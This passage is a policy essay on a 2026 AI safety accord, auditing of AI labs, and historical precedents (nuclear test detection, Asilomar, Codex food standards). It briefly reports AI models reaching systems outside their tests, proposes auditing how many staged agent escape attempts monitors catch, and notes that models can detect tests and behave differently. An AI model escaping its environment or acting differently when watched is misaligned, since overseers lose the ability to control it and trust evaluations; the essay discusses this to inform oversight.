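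Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
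3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It contains nothing equivalent to the tools for slowing AI development that the employees had asked for two months earlier. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

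No expert body is clearly the source of these terms. The safety report covers the same cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but so do the companies' own frameworks. California's working group had recommended independent testing, but that was also in the bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The language on hacking more obviously comes from recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their tests.

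The structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. People from finance were close to the process, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force now carrying out the accord, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body for AI similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the essay had prompted talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body to test models before release.

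At least one company had also started on the third layer before it signed the accord. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that outside evaluators would work on its premises with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it cited both its own earlier promise and the accord. For Anthropic, the accord mostly confirmed an existing plan. If Nvidia or SpaceX hired an auditor, that would be better evidence that the accord had changed something, provided the company had no such plan before September.

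### What compliance would look like

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies and the White House published five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last two columns of the table suggest what would count as weak and as stronger evidence that a company had kept each promise.

| Promise | Date | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
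|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor safety | 31 December 2026 | An announcement | The team's size, and a case in which it delayed a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name | A published scope, and the auditor's other business with the company |
| Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A list of aims | Dated steps that an outsider can check |
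| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | A statement that they exist | The text, with test results |
| Hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | The date of the meeting | The committee's findings and what the company changed |

A company could meet every date and still reveal almost nothing, because the companies set the minimum standards themselves and the auditors have no deadline to finish. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies commit to the internal standards but only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

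The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might pay a firm to spend two weeks reading its policies, while another might let evaluators spend three months with its training logs and staff. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Anthropic made much the same point before the accord when it wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

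Independent auditors will be hard to find in a small market. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture would pass that test if it owned no shares, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and might not want to alarm them. Desai wants auditors to disclose such relationships before they start and to submit their work to independent review. Expertise is scarce too. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

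METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what the public might get from a serious audit. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell how much they were taking on trust. An audit under the accord would be worth considerably less without such a notice.

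The promise about hacking can be tested directly. An auditor could stage 100 attempts by an AI agent to leave its test environment and publish how many the company's monitors caught. If the monitors caught 60 in January and 95 in June, the controls would have improved, whatever the reason. A fall in the number of incidents companies report would be much harder to interpret, because it could also mean they had stopped looking.

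No public authority can fine a company merely for breaking the accord. But SB 53 obliges the companies to follow their safety frameworks, so California could enforce a promise of outside audits if a company wrote it into its framework. Whether the companies add the promise in their next revisions would be good evidence of how firmly they mean to keep it.

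## Advisory work outside AI that lasted: nuclear test detection, gene splicing and food standards

Most expert advice on AI is too recent for anyone to know whether its effects will last, but three older cases have longer records. In 1976, seismologists in Geneva began designing a network to detect nuclear tests. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for gene splicing. A commission created by two UN agencies has published food standards since the 1960s. None of these groups could order anyone to follow its advice, but governments and laboratories still use what they produced. In each case, somebody with power attached consequences to the advice, after between 16 months and 32 years. Because all three cases are successes, they can show how advice lasts but not how often it does.

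### Designing a network without a treaty

Governments had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Official claims about detection were also unreliable. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission said instruments had detected a 1957 underground test from no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km.

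In 1958 experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts to detect nuclear tests. They expected that even with the network, some earthquakes would look suspicious enough to need an inspection. Soviet experts estimated 20 a year and American experts estimated 100. Each estimate suited its government, since Moscow wanted few foreign inspectors on its territory. Nobody built the network, and in 1963 the two countries and Britain banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

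After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments chose its members and gave it the technical job of designing a network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data and centres to process it. The group adopted its reports by consensus. Soviet experts missed the first session but came to later ones.

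By March 1978 the group had a design. More than 50 observatories would send brief readings of each tremor, such as its time and strength, over the World Meteorological Organization's communications network. International centres would combine the readings and could ask for the full recordings of anything interesting. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says this design became the basis for today's network. All three are insiders, and Ringdal was the group's secretary throughout its 20 years, but the group's published reports support the claim.

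The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a full test ban at the time, but the talks ended in 1979 without a treaty. The group continued anyway and ran three worldwide trials.

| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by August 1996; 60 countries took part |
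| Data | Basic readings | Readings and recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Three | Four | One |
| Main result | The weather network could carry the readings in many parts of the world | The centres often disagreed | One centre could handle the expected volume of data |

Participation in the first trial was wider than planned. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), 27 countries had agreed to take part, and ten more came forward after the group appealed for help.

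The second trial went less smoothly. In a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group recorded that about a fifth of 65,000 signal readings arrived late and that more than half of the readings could not be matched to any event. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres. These results would be poor for a system meant to catch a government cheating, but they were useful in a trial because they helped persuade the group that the real system should have a single centre.

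The United States hosted that centre during the third trial, with about 50 staff, at an estimated cost of $30 million a year. Other countries paid for their own stations, and some helped poorer participants. In *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal 1996), the group's secretary admitted that recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and that global coverage was still uneven.

### Keeping politics out of the group

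The group's members sometimes disagreed about whether to work without a treaty in prospect. In 1986 some delegations told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that the work was "organically linked" with progress on a ban. Others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The group recorded both opinions and went on planning. If it had waited for progress on a ban, it would have had much less to offer the diplomats when negotiations began in 1994.

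The group also avoided the most contentious question, whether a particular signal came from a bomb. In 1991, after 15 years of work, it acknowledged that it had not yet studied how to identify the source of a signal, although it called the subject crucial. Similarly, under the eventual treaty, the international centre distributes data and lists of events, and each government decides what they mean. This arrangement probably made it easier for rivals to cooperate, because no government had to let a panel of foreigners accuse it of cheating. But it helps countries with their own seismologists more than those without.

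### How the design entered the treaty

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and collapsed the following year. When governments finally began to negotiate a complete ban, their mandate, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, included taking the group's work into account. They did so in detail. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) describes how the draft treaty matched the system on trial, including its single data centre and two tiers of seismic stations. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations planned for the treaty were already taking part in the trial.

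Diplomats still bargained over where some of the stations would go. China wanted an extra station to listen for underwater sound north of Norway, but Russia refused. Norway broke the deadlock by offering a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could detect sound waves from the ocean. Russia then complained that the network would monitor its Arctic test site better than the American site in Nevada, so the nuclear powers agreed to put a new group of sensors about 250 km from the Nevada site.

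India and Iran opposed the final text of the test ban treaty in Geneva, where the negotiators could act only by consensus. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same approach. But India can still keep the test ban treaty from taking effect, because 44 named countries, including India, must ratify it first.

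Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the test ban treaty before it can enter into force still have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China (CTBTO, 2026). The CTBTO, the body in Vienna preparing for the treaty to take effect, already runs the monitoring network, with nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. More than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are working, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But no country can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it is in force.

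The treaty text therefore came 18 years after the experts' design, and 30 years later it is still not binding. The network exists because the governments that signed in 1996 also agreed to create and fund a temporary preparatory organisation.

### What the seismologists can take credit for

The group did not persuade governments to stop testing. The CTBTO counts ten nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before, but the Soviet Union had already stopped in 1990. The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for much of the decline.

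Governments would probably have put some kind of seismic network in the treaty even without the group. They included three other monitoring methods that it had not designed, which detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. The group contributed a seismic system that scientists from dozens of countries had already tried out, along with people trained to run it. Console notes that many members later worked for the Vienna organisation or represented their governments there. This fits Haas's account of how experts gain lasting influence.

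The United States paid for much of the science because it wanted to monitor Soviet tests. By 1970 it had spent about $450 million on one seismic research programme. That interest helps explain why the work survived, but not why the Soviet Union took part or why so many smaller countries offered data. The network has since acquired other uses, such as tsunami warnings, which give governments a reason to fund it while the treaty is not in force.

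### Asilomar and the conditions on a grant

Biologists' advice took effect much sooner. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

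In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines. The request to postpone experiments had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

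About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and described four levels of containment:

- **Minimal:** workers wear lab coats, do not eat in the laboratory and disinfect spills promptly.
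- **Low:** access is limited, and procedures that create airborne droplets take place in safety cabinets.
- **Moderate:** workers wear gloves, and the laboratory keeps its air pressure low so that air flows inwards.
- **High:** the laboratory has airlocks and treats its waste, and workers change clothes and shower.

For riskier experiments, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

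The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the meeting and almost two years after the letter. They kept the idea of four levels of physical containment and also set out levels of biological containment. Laboratories had to comply to get NIH money, which turned a professional agreement into a condition of funding, and their institutions had to set up safety committees. The NIH penalised Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost federal funding in the early 1980s after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

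The scientists deserve more credit here than most of the AI experts considered so far, because they identified the danger, asked a particular agency to act and supplied the outline of its rules. The NIH might have written guidelines eventually, but there is little sign that it would have done it by 1976 without the letter and the meeting.

The NIH still applies a revised version of the guidelines, which have lasted partly because it was willing to loosen them. From 1978 it relaxed many restrictions as experiments continued without the feared accidents and new studies suggested the risks were lower than scientists had assumed. Researchers who thought the original rules excessive therefore had less reason to fight the whole system.

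### What the biologists left off the agenda

Asilomar's organisers concentrated on accidental harm from laboratory work. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, although both already worried the public. The narrower agenda made it easier to agree in four days, but it also meant that the participants discussed the problem they were best equipped to solve themselves.

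Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and politics, has more recently criticised the use of Asilomar as a model for governing new technology, because Asilomar let researchers define which risks the public should worry about. The people who lived near the laboratories had almost no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT, then adopted its own rules.

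The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Discussing weapons at Asilomar probably would not have stopped that programme, but safety rules for laboratories that chose to cooperate could not affect it.

Asilomar also supports the substitution argument better than the EU's ethics guidelines do. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in the late 1970s, some of which would have extended the rules to private companies. None became law. Scientists lobbied against them, arguing that the NIH guidelines were sufficient and that new evidence pointed to lower risks, so the guidelines probably helped prevent legislation. It is less clear whether this harmed the public, since the accidents the bills were meant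 to prevent did not happen.

### A food standard that the EU first ignored

Of the three efforts, the Codex Alimentarius Commission waited longest for its work to have legal consequences. The UN's food and health agencies set it up in the early 1960s, and it first met in 1963. Its member governments negotiate standards on subjects such as additives, pesticide residues, hygiene and labels, while separate scientific committees assess the risks. The commission seeks consensus but can vote if that fails. For its first three decades, a country that ignored a Codex standard usually faced no legal consequence.

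This changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established and its agreements took effect. Under the agreement on food safety, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. A companion agreement covers other product rules, including many labels, and requires governments to base them on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Neither agreement made Codex standards compulsory, but exporters' governments could now use them in a legal dispute.

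In 2001, Peru brought a complaint over an EU rule on tinned fish. The 1989 regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which fishermen catch mainly around Europe. Peru exported a related species from the Pacific. A 1978 Codex standard allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a distinguishing word or phrase, such as the name of a country or region.

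The EU objected that the standard did not count because Codex had not shown that it was adopted by consensus. In September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body, which works much like a court, ruled that a standard could be relevant without consensus. It also agreed that the Codex approach would protect consumers from confusion, since the label would identify the fish. The EU changed its regulation in 2003.

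The case comes close to a controlled comparison. When the EU adopted its rule in 1989, the Codex standard had already existed for 11 years. The relevant text was much the same in 2003, but by then Peru could enforce an obligation to use it. The EU had defended its rule through two rounds of litigation, so it very probably would not have changed the rule voluntarily. Experts and officials had written the solution into the standard, but the EU adopted it because of the WTO.

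Even when WTO rules give a standard legal force, a rich government can ignore it and accept the penalties if its voters care enough. In 1995 Codex members approved standards for growth hormones in cattle by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from treated cattle and won in 1998, because the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs, including American ones on about $117 million of its exports a year.

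Linking Codex to trade law also made agreement harder, because governments had more reason to fight over a text that could be used against them. In 2012 Codex approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Such a narrow vote is poor evidence of an international consensus, though the standard may still be legally useful to exporters.

The legal backing for the standards can weaken too. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot rule, unless it has agreed to another procedure. Codex standards still help countries that cannot afford to develop their own, but Peru would find it harder to repeat its victory.

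### Speed of change

These cases differ from AI most obviously in how much time the experts had. In the 1970s the Geneva group planned to send seismic data over telex links carrying 80 bits per second, and by 1991 it was exchanging about 3 megabytes a day. But the waves from an underground explosion remained the same, so most of what the group learned in 1984 was still useful in 1996. A test of what AI models can do can now become outdated in months.

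Asilomar's timetable looks more realistic for AI. Biologists issued a warning before they understood the risk, agreed on provisional precautions within seven months and left an agency to revise them. California's first frontier AI law came about three months after the state's working group reported, so legislators can also move quickly. Revising the law is harder, because only the legislature can change which developers it covers, whereas the NIH could change its guidelines without waiting for Congress.

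### Private control of the technology

The NIH had influence over university biologists because it paid for their work. Its guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many said they would comply. The leading AI developers are in a similar position to those companies. They raise their own funds, so safety conditions on government research grants would hardly affect them.

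The sardine case may be a better guide. Peru's exporters did not depend on EU grants, but they wanted to sell in the EU, and the EU wanted to avoid losing a trade case. Access to a market can influence companies that a public funder cannot. For AI, this would mean a condition of sale like the one President Macron proposed at Bridgetown. It would work less well for a model that a company kept for its own research, because there would be no sale to block.

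Secrecy is another difference. Biologists at Asilomar could describe their experiments to one another because they expected to publish them, whereas an AI company may treat such details as trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

### Missing measurement methods

The seismologists spent most of their 20 years on measurement, which gave rival governments something they could check. A better method proved useful in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions of similar size at their own test sites. One standard measurement from a Norwegian station gave the Soviet explosion a magnitude of 6.9 and the American one 5.1. This seemed to support American suspicions that the Soviet Union was breaking an earlier limit on test size. According to Ringdal and colleagues, a different measurement from Norway was consistent with the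 limit, and the dispute over Soviet compliance faded.

Food inspectors have similar advantages. Laboratories in Lima and Hamburg can test samples from the same shipment for a pesticide and compare the results in milligrams per kilogram. AI researchers have no agreed unit for how likely a model is to deceive people or how much it could help with a weapon. Models can also detect some tests and respond differently. A government could try to muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the rock's response would not depend on whether scientists were monitoring it.

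Asilomar shows that experts can act without good measurements. The participants estimated the risks, set stricter precautions where they were unsure and relied on later research to correct their mistakes. This is a fair argument against waiting for perfect AI tests. However, the NIH could relax its rules because years of experiments had given some reassurance. A few years without a disaster would be less reassuring about AI if each new generation of models could do things the last one could not.

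Suppose government institutes in five countries tested the same AI model and agreed on only 40 percent of its dangerous abilities. The result would be embarrassing, but it would show them where their methods differ. Several institutes have run smaller joint tests of this kind since 2024. The seismologists' experience in the Geneva trials suggests repeating these tests on a larger scale and publishing the disagreements.

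### Rivalry between states

American and Soviet seismologists worked together through some of the worst years of the Cold War, so rivalry between the United States and China need not prevent technical cooperation on AI. But the rivalry may still delay any agreement that uses the results. The seismologists had a tested design and willing participants for ten years before governments negotiated the treaty.

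Cooperation was easier in some ways for the seismologists. A sensitive station can detect an explosion thousands of kilometres away, so a government can monitor a rival without its permission. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's abilities from abroad this way. Inspectors would need access to the model or the computers it runs on, and a government might suspect them of stealing its technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had also each carried out hundreds of nuclear tests before they stopped. A country that expects its next AI model to bring a large economic or military advantage has more to lose from a limit.

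AI experts may find it easier to agree on technical methods before a legislature decides what to do with them. Governments settled the sardine standard in 1978, when little depended on it. Members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act know from the start that their texts can acquire legal force, so they have a strong reason to fight over every clause.

Incident reporting would be a good subject for this approach because governments already say they want it. Twenty countries could use a common form to report on the same ten past incidents and see how often they recorded the same facts. They would not need to agree on who was to blame or whether to have a treaty. If a serious accident later persuaded them to require such reports, they would already have a working form.
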